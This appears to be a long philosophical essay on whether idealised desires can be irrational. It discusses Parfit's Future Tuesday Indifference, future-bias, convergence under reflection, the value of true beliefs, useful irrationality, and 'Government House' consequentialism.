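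In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire can therefore be open to rational criticism simply because it gives the person no reason to act on it. Suppose someone with a Doomsday Machine knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and still has the preference Hume described. A theory that tells people to do what they would want after ideal deliberation implies that he would be rational to switch the machine on.

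Defenders of such a theory could say that nobody thinking clearly would want that. If they make this true by definition, they have to decide which desires are irrational before they can say what thinking clearly is. If they mean it as a prediction, it is hard to know whether they are right. Even if they are, Parfit says, their theory would not explain what is wrong with the desire and would only let us hope that nobody ends up with it.

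Parfit doesn't think most strange desires are irrational. He loves cold showers, which other people hate, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. He says the same of hating the squeak of chalk while not minding other squeaks that sound almost the same. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, for no reason, and Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". He mainly criticises people who draw an arbitrary line to choose between pains, or between the people who will suffer them.

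### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. Parfit calls him irrational for preferring the worse of two pains only because it will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

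Nobody is like this, so Parfit adds two cases that are closer to ordinary life. Many people care less about a pain the further in the future it is. One imaginary man instead cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously when there is a flood within a mile of his home, but cares little about people a mile and a quarter away. Like the man who cares only about his own bank of the river, he minds less about the people further away, and isn't following a policy to limit his giving.

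Parfit does not think it irrational to care more about one's own community. He allows that someone who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational. So by his test, a man who helps everyone within a mile can be criticised in a way that a complete egoist might escape. Parfit is criticising the one-mile cutoff, not how much the man cares, so irrational values need not be worse than rational ones. In a 1995 interview, Parfit said that indifference to Tuesdays is like our ordinary bias towards the near, only more obviously arbitrary.

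### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on their own values, answered Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Richard Chappell sets out her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street asks what the man is like on Tuesdays and considers two answers.

One possibility is that his attitude changes at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. He would then arrange on Monday to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday try to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so we may be objecting to how he treats that person rather than to a failure of reason.

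He would also have trouble getting anything done. Suppose he can postpone the operation for a fee of $50. On Tuesday morning he minds the pain he is about to feel, so he pays to move the operation to the following Tuesday, which doesn't bother him yet. He does the same every week and never has the operation. An idealised self with any foresight would notice this, but he needn't conclude that he should start caring about future Tuesdays. He could instead find a surgeon who doesn't allow postponements.

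The other answer is that he doesn't mind the pain when Tuesday comes either. Street calls this version of him Indy. A quirk of evolution has given Indy a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't seem irrational, since he schedules his pain for the day when it won't make him suffer.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. If Indy were in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. Chappell therefore proposes a third version, a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preference is about Tuesday as such. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as on any other day.

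Chappell offers a choice to tell Indy apart from the man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays. A machine can give them intense suffering on Tuesday, after making them believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The truly indifferent man chooses the intense suffering. If Indy does the same, he no longer looks reasonable, and if he chooses the moderate suffering, he cared about suffering on Tuesdays all along.

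This seems a good reply to the claim that a full description makes the man look sane, but it doesn't refute Hume. Chappell concludes that the man *seems* irrational, and Street could explain that by saying he is so unlike anyone we know. Neither Chappell nor Street can name a fact he has overlooked or an inference he has got wrong, so more information and better logic wouldn't change his values.

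Sobel, who defends idealisation against Enoch, offers subjectivists a way to criticise the man who doesn't care on Monday about his pain on Tuesday. It relies on a principle discussed in Shemmer (2020), *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Anyone in agony wants it to stop, so the man will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the pain, and by this principle he has one on Monday too. Shemmer objects that this assumes what Sobel needs to show, that future concerns count in the present. If you expect to become obsessed with money but are indifferent to the prospect now, the principle seems to require you to start saving for that future self. Shemmer himself holds that future reasons count now for some people on some occasions.

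Even if Sobel is right, his principle covers only a person's own future. It gives the man who helps only people within a mile of him no reason to help those just beyond it.

### Gibbard's anorexic

Gibbard imagines a woman with anorexia who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. She knows exactly what starving involves, has pictured it vividly, and has no conflicting desires. Her preference meets the standards of most theories of idealisation, but most of us still think it makes no sense for her to starve.

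Real cases partly resemble this one. *Pathologizing Values* (Gadsby 2025) says that many people with anorexia value thinness above their work, their relationships and their health, and refuse treatment because it would make them gain weight. Some patients identify with these values and don't experience them as an illness. But real patients may also misjudge their own bodies, and starvation may affect their thinking. Idealisation could correct both problems, and many patients might then want to recover, whereas Gibbard stipulates that his imaginary woman would not.

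Parfit's objection to arbitrary lines doesn't apply to her, because plenty of people care about their figure and she differs from them in how much she cares. We also can't object merely that she puts something above her life, since a hunger striker does that too, and we may admire him. We think his cause could be worth dying for and that thinness couldn't. Anyone who calls the woman irrational therefore has to judge how much things matter, which goes further than noticing that a distinction has no reason behind it.

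Gibbard's own account of "rational" allows this. He thinks that to call an action rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. So even though the woman accepts norms that require her to starve, we can call her irrational because we accept norms that forbid it. We don't have to claim that she has missed something by her own standards.

### Pain in the past

Most real people also share a preference that is hard to defend in terms of how much pain it involves. Parfit asks you to imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. You are there for an operation for which the surgeon can't use anaesthetics, and afterwards a drug makes patients forget it. The nurse isn't sure which patient you are. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or you will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope they had the ten-hour operation, although this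 would mean nine more hours of pain in their lives.

Philosophers call this preference future-bias. Phillips (2021) points out in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* that many of them consider it obviously rational. But many people also consider it irrational to put off a pain until next month if it will then be worse, and the usual explanation is that the date of a pain doesn't affect how bad it is. The same explanation counts against preferring pain to be in the past. Our inability to change the past doesn't account for the preference, because if you were certain to be tortured this afternoon and could do nothing to prevent it, you would still mind that more than torture that was already over.

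In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) reports several objections by the philosopher David Brink. The preference reverses as time passes, since you would choose the short operation if both were still ahead of you. The bias also seems to cover pleasure and pain but not other goods and harms, since Brink thinks he might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. And we don't usually have it on behalf of people who are far away. If you heard that a stranger in another country had either suffered for ten hours yesterday or would suffer for one hour today, you would probably hope for the one hour.

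Dougherty adds an argument about trade-offs. He imagines a woman, Victoria, who counts five hours of past pain or pleasure as equal to one hour in the future. On Friday she is deciding whether to spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. We can score what matters to her as follows:

| | Before the hour | After the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mow the lawn | 15 for a tidy lawn, −10 for the work: total 5 | 15 for a tidy lawn, −2 for the work: total 13 |
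| Sunbathe | 10 | 2 |

A woman chooses to sunbathe for an hour, and as soon as the hour is over she wishes she had mown the lawn instead. She hasn't learned anything about lawns or sunshine in the meantime.

In another case her bias affects what she does. On Saturday evening she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a fair contribution. On Sunday, after working five hours, she counts them as only one because they are now in the past, so she thinks she still owes four. If she worked those too, the nine hours would count as 1.8. She would have to work 25 hours in total before her past efforts counted as five.

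Something has clearly gone wrong on the riverbank, but Victoria could correct it without giving up her bias altogether. She could measure her contribution by how unpleasant each hour was when she worked it, which doesn't change afterwards, and still be glad that the work was over. So Dougherty's examples count against using the bias to decide how much one thing is worth in terms of another, but less clearly against the patient's relief in hospital. He accepts that no single argument is likely to persuade people that future-bias is irrational, and hopes that several together will gradually weaken their confidence.

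Phillips thinks both sides are wrong, because future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. On this view, we can assess a preference only if the person could in principle form it by reflecting on the alternatives. Someone who prefers a round square to a round triangle can't sensibly be called irrational, since she can't picture either. And to reflect properly on a pain, she must imagine it from the inside. Phillips argues that future-biased preferences can't meet conditions like these. The difficulty is that an hour of surgery imagined from the inside is much the same whether it was yesterday or will be tomorrow.

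The patient could reply that she doesn't need to imagine anything as past, because the thought "it's over" is what relieves her. The argument may also excuse too much. Agony feels no different on a Tuesday, so if the argument protects the patient from criticism, it might protect Parfit's man as well.

Some future-bias may depend on thoughts that a fully informed, idealised self would correct. A study that Phillips cited found that people care less about past pain partly because they think they can't affect it, but the bias remained when they supposed they could. Brink suspects that we prefer pain to be past partly because waiting for it is unpleasant, and that evolution may have given us the bias whether or not it makes sense. An idealised self would know all this and could leave the unpleasant waiting out of the comparison. But learning where a preference came from doesn't show that it is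 mistaken, since evolution presumably also made us dislike pain. Many fully informed patients would probably still hope for the ten hours.

How we idealise the patient could matter more than what information we give her. If we ask what she would want for herself, in that bed and knowing everything, she would probably want the pain to be over. If we follow Railton and ask what her idealised self would want on her behalf, we are closer to asking about someone else. People tend not to have future-bias about distant strangers, so an idealised adviser looking at her life from outside might hope that she had only the one hour of pain.

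### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Several philosophers have hoped to show that reason limits what people can want for its own sake, without relying on a direct judgement that some ends are irrational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. They would know the facts and adjust their desires to form the most coherent and unified set they could find. He took some encouragement from past moral changes, such as the rejection of slavery. He thought that without this convergence, there would be no reasons for action of the kind we ordinarily believe in.

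Smith can use the requirement of unity to criticise the man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. A concern for all of one's future pain is simpler than a concern with an exception for one day of the week, so the man would unify his desires by dropping the exception. A Humean can answer that the man would unify them just as well by ceasing to care about future pain on any day. A strong preference for unity would also count against attachments that we want to keep. A father's special concern for his own children is an exception to an equal concern for all children, and few of us think he would be more rational without it.

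In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that past moral agreement tells us much about where reflection would lead. People agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. They also have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation while the US government was pressing for a ban. And people have not reflected very much yet, so their views could still diverge, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres whatever directions they take, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

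Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that idealisation leaves too many choices open. People have to decide how to weigh their first intuitions against simplicity, how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, and how far from their present values they are willing to go. Someone who became a subjectivist because she doubted that there are objective standards in ethics has little reason to believe that there is a single correct way to make these choices. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, different people may end up with different values.

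This is a strong argument against complete agreement, which is Moorhouse and MacAskill's main concern. They think that even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best, and could each see the other's ideal future as a great waste. But people who disagree about that could still all reject indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. So reflection could remove the most arbitrary ends without producing a shared morality.

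### Does acting for reasons commit us to anything?

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, looks for a limit on ends in what it takes to act for reasons at all. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason, so she needs some conception of herself, for example as a mother or a teacher, to decide which desires to act on.
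2. These roles give her reasons only because she endorses them.
3. She needs to endorse some role or other because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons.
4. In treating any role as a source of reasons, she therefore commits herself to valuing her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose and reflect.
5. Reasons are public, so if her humanity gives reasons to others, theirs gives reasons to her.

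If this argument works, anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people, and an idealised self who understood her own commitments would know it. The man who cares only about people within a mile would have to care about people farther away too. The argument might also apply to the Tuesday man, since Korsgaard has argued elsewhere that people can carry out plans only if they treat their future selves as themselves.

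Humeans usually reject the last two steps. A woman can love her children without valuing her capacity to love them, and even if she does value it, she can value it because it is hers. Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, a Roman emperor who wants only to make others suffer. Caligula may value his own power of choice and see other people's only as something to crush. Humeans find no contradiction in his outlook, but they have to say what reasons he has. If a person's reasons depend on his values, as Street thinks, Caligula seems to have reason to torture people.

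Walden says the disagreement is about where standards for action could come from. For Korsgaard, they can come from "practical reason as such", which is the same in everyone. For a Humean, they come from what a particular person cares about, so if nothing you care about favours avoiding some pain, you have no reason to avoid it. Enoch also objects to arguments like Korsgaard's, separately from his challenge to idealisation. Even if acting for reasons does commit people to certain values, someone could ask why she should be an agent in that sense and not a "shmagent", who does much the same things without being committed to those values.

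### Would a good reasoner notice that Tuesday doesn't matter?

A simpler hope is that general reasoning ability would be enough. People who reason well are good at spotting distinctions that make no difference. A scientist would soon stop recording the day of the week if it never affected her results. It would be strange if someone with that ability looked at his own preferences and never wondered why he treated Tuesdays differently.

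He might well wonder, but the scientist has a test that he lacks. She ignores the day of the week because it doesn't help her predict anything. To apply her skill to his preferences, he needs a test for when a difference between pains matters. If a difference matters only when it affects how much the pains hurt, then whether a pain falls on a Tuesday doesn't matter. But he doesn't accept that test for Tuesdays, and no experiment will show him that he is wrong. He says he minds pain on Wednesdays because it hurts, but if we ask why that matters, he has nothing to add, and neither do we. Hume's followers conclude that everyone has some preferences they can't justify further, and that his are unusual.

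The hope is more reasonable for actual people, because most of us are uncomfortable with a distinction we can't explain. Other people also press us to explain it. Gibbard wrote in the London Review of Books that morality "can't just be a system of arbitrary taboos" and that it needs a rationale to be worth heeding. A flood victim who lives just over a mile away can ask her generous neighbour why he gave her nothing, and he may be ashamed of his answer.

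But some of those affected by an arbitrary line can't question it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much of our moral progress happened because groups who suffered discrimination spoke up for themselves, which chickens can't do. People also get rid of the discomfort by inventing reasons. The man by the river may persuade himself that people on the far bank are lazy. Idealisation would correct that belief, and he might then start to care about them, or he might find that he still doesn't care without the excuse.

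### What each view implies about idealised values

If Parfit is right, idealised values can be irrational even when they are consistent and rest on no mistake about ordinary facts. A person who knew everything would know that a pain's being on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, but she could still prefer it if that knowledge didn't move her. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong, for example, necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if it does, people may prefer not to find out what they ought to do, and if it doesn't, they may find out and carry on as before.

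On Hume's view, we can criticise only mistaken beliefs and badly chosen means as irrational. An idealised self has neither, so none of her ends are irrational. Her ends could be as peculiar as the Tuesday man's or as cruel as Caligula's, and a Humean could object to them only on other grounds, such as that they are horrible. Gibbard can still call such ends irrational, but he would be applying norms that she may not accept.

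Smith and Korsgaard offer more protection, if their arguments work. If Smith is right, a fully rational person has no end that other fully rational people would reject in her place, so an end peculiar to her would show that she had not been fully idealised. Korsgaard's argument would exclude cruelty and indifference to other people, but it might allow many harmless taboos, such as a refusal to whistle indoors, because someone can hold them and still value humanity.

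The designers of an extrapolation procedure could also add a rule that removes arbitrary ends. Nobody would object to removing Future Tuesday Indifference. But they would then have to decide whether the patient may be glad that her ten hours are over, and whether a father may save his own child first. More facts about surgery or children would not settle those questions, so the rule would reflect the designers' own view of which distinctions matter.

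## Would a fully informed person still want to be rational?

A fully informed person would want to be rational about most things, because otherwise she would rarely get what she wanted. But she might have good reasons to want a few false beliefs, or to be irrational for a while. She might also want different things for herself than for her actual self, who knows much less.

### Being rational and caring about it

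Idealisation makes a person good at reasoning, but she may not value reasoning as a result. A man can reason well enough to know that his horoscope is worthless, yet care so little about reasoning that he plans his day by it anyway. People can also value reasoning and be bad at it, like someone who collects books about logical fallacies but often commits them.

Parfit makes a similar distinction in discussing the self-interest theory, which holds that it is rational to do whatever would make your own life go best. Like any theory of rationality, it requires people to act rationally, but it doesn't follow that rationality is one of the things they should aim for. That depends on what makes a life go well. If only happiness counts, being rational is just a means to it. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, rationality may be one of them. If a good life is one in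 which you get what you want, rationality matters in itself only to people who want it. Parfit adds that a mere means can still matter a great deal, as a rock does to someone clinging to it to stay alive.

### Stich's genie

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), a summary of two chapters of his 1990 book, Stich imagines a powerful genie who offers to change how our minds work. One change would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most of us would not find it especially tempting once we understood what makes a belief true.

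Stich argues that most of us will see nothing desirable in truth for its own sake. Suppose a belief is a brain state. To call it true, we match it with a way the world might be and then check whether the world is that way. When Stich believes that Thales drank water, we match one part of his brain state with an ancient Greek sage and another part with H₂O, largely because chains of causes connect those parts to the man and the liquid. But philosophers have imagined a liquid called XYZ that seems just like water but is chemically different. If we matched the second part with "H₂O or XYZ" instead, the belief would be what Stich calls TRUE* as long as Thales drank either liquid. We could define any number of properties like this, and Stich thinks it is a historical accident that we inherited the idea of truth rather than one of the others. He argues in the same way that there is nothing special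 about our idea of a justified belief.

Stich also thinks that some of these other properties would be more useful than truth. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, retells Stich's story about Harry, who believes that his flight leaves at nine when it actually leaves at eight. He misses the flight, and it crashes. We could define a property that is the same as truth, except that it counts nine as the correct departure time for this flight. Harry is better off with beliefs that have this property than with true ones.

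The first part of Stich's argument is less damaging than it looks. A woman who wonders whether her husband loves her is interested in her husband, not in how to match brain states with the world. If she learned that people could have matched them differently, she would still want to know whether he loves her. But Stich may be right about the more general wish to have true beliefs, whatever they are about. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, sees no value in believing truly that a ball of dust on his floor last Tuesday was two inches long. A person who knew everything would have millions of beliefs like that, and she might not care about most of them.

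### What it takes to buy a toaster

In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith (1993) replies that truth matters to anyone who wants anything. Someone who cares only about happiness might have a mind that produces whichever beliefs make them happiest. To choose well between two toasters, they have to work out what each would do and which results they would like more. But they will believe whatever they are happiest believing about these things, so they may well buy the toaster that makes them less happy. The same problem would arise with any other aim. Kornblith concludes that everyone has a practical reason to want a mind that reliably finds the truth, though he allows that people also need other things from their minds, such as speed.

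Loewer defends truth by putting numbers on Harry's choice. Harry can leave home at seven, in time for either flight, or at eight, in time only for the later one. The outcomes are worth this much to him:

| | Flight at eight, safe | Flight at eight, crashes | Flight at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at seven | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

Harry thinks that the two departure times are equally likely and that an eight o'clock flight has a 2% chance of crashing. If he doesn't check the time, he should leave at seven, which is worth 9.9 on average. The average rises to 10.4 if he finds out the right time and acts on it, and falls to 9 if he always ends up believing the wrong time.

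So it is best for Harry to find out the right time, even though the wrong belief would save his life on this occasion. He can't plan to be wrong only when the plane is going to crash, because he would have to know about the crash, and then he could stay at home. In cases like this, a false belief helps only because the person is missing some other fact.

Loewer's argument covers only beliefs that affect decisions and excludes any reward for holding a belief. He accepts that a large enough reward could make a false belief worth having.

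### Beliefs that Kornblith's argument doesn't protect

Kornblith assumes that a mind built to serve our interests would produce mostly false beliefs. McGrath points out that Stich needn't accept this. Such a mind could form true beliefs about toasters, steep drops and oncoming cars, but form whatever beliefs were most useful about religion, politics and its owner's good qualities. Someone who shares the opinions of the leading people in her society may benefit whether or not those opinions are true.

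It is less clear whether human minds can work like this. A man who believes he is a brilliant investor because it cheers him up may one day rely on that belief when investing his savings. McGrath thinks we would need evidence about which ways of forming beliefs people are capable of. If we can't stop useful falsehoods from affecting our decisions, we might do better to seek the truth about everything.

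The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that being rational in one's beliefs isn't a matter of pursuing goals. In one of his examples, you would rather not know how a film ends, but a stranger on the bus gives it away. You have an excellent reason to believe him, even though the belief serves none of your goals and defeats your goal of not knowing the ending.

McGrath reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the strength of two reasons. When he moves his car a few feet from his driveway to a quiet street, he has some reason to wear a seat belt, because it is a good general habit, but a little discomfort could outweigh that reason. If he thinks his cat is outside and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, he has an overwhelming reason to change his mind. That reason is too strong to come only from the general benefits of believing the truth.

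If Kelly and McGrath are right, a false belief held against the evidence is irrational however much good it does. But its irrationality doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid it. Once you have heard the stranger, you ought to believe him, but you would also have had a good reason to cover your ears before he spoke.

### The price of a comforting belief

Suppose an old man believes that his eyesight is as good as ever, and it isn't. The belief gives him pleasure worth 20 points a year. It also makes him more likely to have an accident, which would cost him 1,000 points. If p is the extra chance of an accident each year, the belief is worth

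20 − 1,000p.

This is zero when p is 2%. Below that the belief does him more good than harm, and above it the reverse:

| | Extra chance of an accident | Expected cost | Value of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| He walks everywhere | 0.1% | 1 | +19 |
| He sometimes drives by day | 2% | 20 | 0 |
| He drives most nights | 5% | 50 | −30 |

These figures leave out anyone he might hit. If an accident would cost other people another 1,000 points, the balance turns at 1%.

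The man can't do this calculation himself. To estimate p, he would have to know how bad his eyesight is, and then he would lose the comfort. Parfit describes a dying man who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist also has to make him forget the visit, since he couldn't keep the belief if he remembered where it came from.

Forgetting makes such beliefs risky because the person can't reconsider them. The old man may be safe while he walks everywhere, but if his daughter moves to the country and he starts driving to see her, he won't know that his belief has become dangerous. His idealised self knows how well he sees and how often he drives, and so could tell when the belief was no longer worth keeping.

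### The robber and the drug

A person can also have a good reason to give up rationality altogether for a short time. Parfit's example develops an idea from *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who can't arrive for at least 15 minutes. The robber says he will start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless the man opens a safe full of gold within five minutes.

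If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can report his car's number. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show he is serious. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling around the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more.

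The robber's threats no longer work, because they depended on the man wanting to avoid what the robber threatened. The man also doesn't look like someone who will write down a number plate, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. The robber can only leave before the police arrive. The drug is dangerous, since the man might hurt himself or his children, but he has no gun, and the danger is much smaller than the one he was in before.

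Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does afterwards is very irrational. The man had a good reason to become someone who would ask for torture, but that doesn't make asking for it sensible. A fully informed father would drink the drug too, unless the information revealed another way out.

This drug soon wears off, but some kinds of irrationality are useful only if they last. Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at night. The only other driver would take him home in return for a large reward, which he can't pay until they get there. Parfit supposes that he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and that he can't lie convincingly. Once he was home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. The driver can see this and leaves him there. He would have been better off as a person who keeps promises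 even when doing so is worse for him. According to the self-interest theory, he should therefore become such a person, although he would be acting irrationally whenever he kept a promise of this kind.

Many people would say that keeping the promise is rational and that the self-interest theory is wrong. Parfit allows that they may be right, but denies that the benefits of being trustworthy can prove it. He imagines two people on an island, one of whom always carries out his threats and uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave escapes by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and letting the bomber see this belief. The bomber later forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. He had a good reason to acquire his belief, but it was still irrational to act on it when that meant dying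 for a coconut.

The philosopher David Gauthier held instead that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. Parfit returned to the question in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), his contribution to a book of essays for Gauthier. The coconut example seems to favour Parfit. The belief was a good gamble when the slave acquired it, but the gamble had already failed by the time he had to choose between a coconut and his life.

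### What she would want for herself

A fully informed person has no need to learn how to reason from evidence, just as she has no need to look up cinema times. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to take a statistics course. If her good were whatever her idealised self would want for itself, Ruth would have no reason to take the course, or to check a rumour before repeating it.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by explaining a thing in terms of what would happen under certain conditions, while overlooking how those conditions would change the thing being explained. The fallacy can also make reasoning look too attractive. Ruth's idealised self never makes a mistake in logic and might love spending her evenings on long proofs, but Ruth might find them miserable.

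Bernard Williams thought that any rational person who deliberates has a general interest in knowing the facts, though Sobel disputes his use of this idea to justify idealisation. Even if Williams is right, Ruth's idealised self already knows the facts, so evidence might not be among the things she still wants.

Railton and Michael Smith avoid the problem by relying on the idealised self's advice, and she would probably want Ruth to take the course.

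This gives Ruth a reason to learn, but it can also give people reasons to keep their illusions, as it might for the man with his father's letters in the attic. The old man's idealised self can't take comfort in believing his eyesight is good, because that self knows it isn't. If we asked the idealised self only what it wanted for itself, the belief would never come up. But as the old man's adviser, the idealised self can consider how the belief affects someone who is able to hold it, and might want him to keep it as long as he never drives.

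She might give similar advice about rituals and loyalties. A widower sets a place for his wife every Sunday, and half believes that she notices. Even if his idealised self knew that she didn't, it might want him to carry on. Another person's idealised self might want her to stand by her friends without weighing the evidence each time someone accuses them, because friendships like that could do her more good than an occasional betrayal would do harm.

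Railton wanted an account of a person's good that the person would not find "intolerably alienating". The old man might well feel alienated from a good that depended on keeping him ignorant. That doesn't prove the recommendation wrong, but explaining it to him would ruin it. It is therefore odd to call it "advice", since someone else would have to carry it out without his knowledge.

His adviser would also have to consider how much he minds being deceived. Suppose he would rather know the truth about himself, and a false belief makes his life 25 points a year worse even if he never finds out. This outweighs the 20 points of pleasure, so the belief isn't worth keeping even if he never leaves the house. Other people may care much less, so two idealised advisers who reasoned equally well could recommend the truth to one person and an illusion to another.

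### Keeping a rule and forgetting the reason

Whole moralities could work like the old man's belief. Parfit discusses consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever makes things go best. Things might go better if people believed that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse whenever they did it. Consequentialism would then imply that they should believe this, even on versions of the theory where stealing is wrong only because of its effects. To change their beliefs, people might have to hypnotise one another, bring up their children differently and hide what they had done from future historians.

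Suppose settlers on an island discover that the shellfish in one bay are poisonous every summer. They doubt their children will listen to a lecture about poison, so they say a sea spirit has forbidden fishing there. Their grandchildren still obey the rule, and nobody falls ill. Is the grandchildren's morality irrational?

The settlers had a good reason to invent the spirit, but that doesn't make believing in it rational. Parfit says rationality can't be "inherited" in this way. But the grandchildren may have their own reasons to believe. If the elders have been right about most things, and the few people who ignored the rule became ill, a child who avoids the bay is responding sensibly to her evidence, even though the story is false. She would be irrational if nothing could change her mind, not even tests showing that the shellfish had become safe.

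People can also follow a rule rationally without thinking about the reason for it. A nurse doesn't need to remind herself about germs every time she washes her hands. *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* (1984) accepts that a moral outlook can alienate people from their personal commitments, but argues that this need not make consequentialism self-defeating. A parent could accept the theory and still comfort her child without first calculating the effects. Like the nurse, she could remember her reasons if someone asked, and change her habits if they turned out to be harmful. The islanders can't do this, because nobody told them the real reason.

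This becomes dangerous when circumstances change. If the poison spreads to the next bay, the islanders will keep fishing there, because the spirit never mentioned it. Parfit worries that people who had replaced consequentialism with a more useful morality might fail to revise it, even if it made a nuclear war more likely. He suggests that a few people should keep their original beliefs and convincing evidence of the deception, which they would reveal if the new morality became disastrous.

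Idealised people could recommend a morality like this to their actual selves without making any mistake, but the people who lived by it would hold a false belief and might have no way to correct it. Williams called such arrangements "Government House" consequentialism, because they treat most people like the natives of a colony. Parfit agrees that we can't welcome this. On the island, it might be enough for one family to keep the settlers' notes about the shellfish, provided the others would believe them over the spirit.
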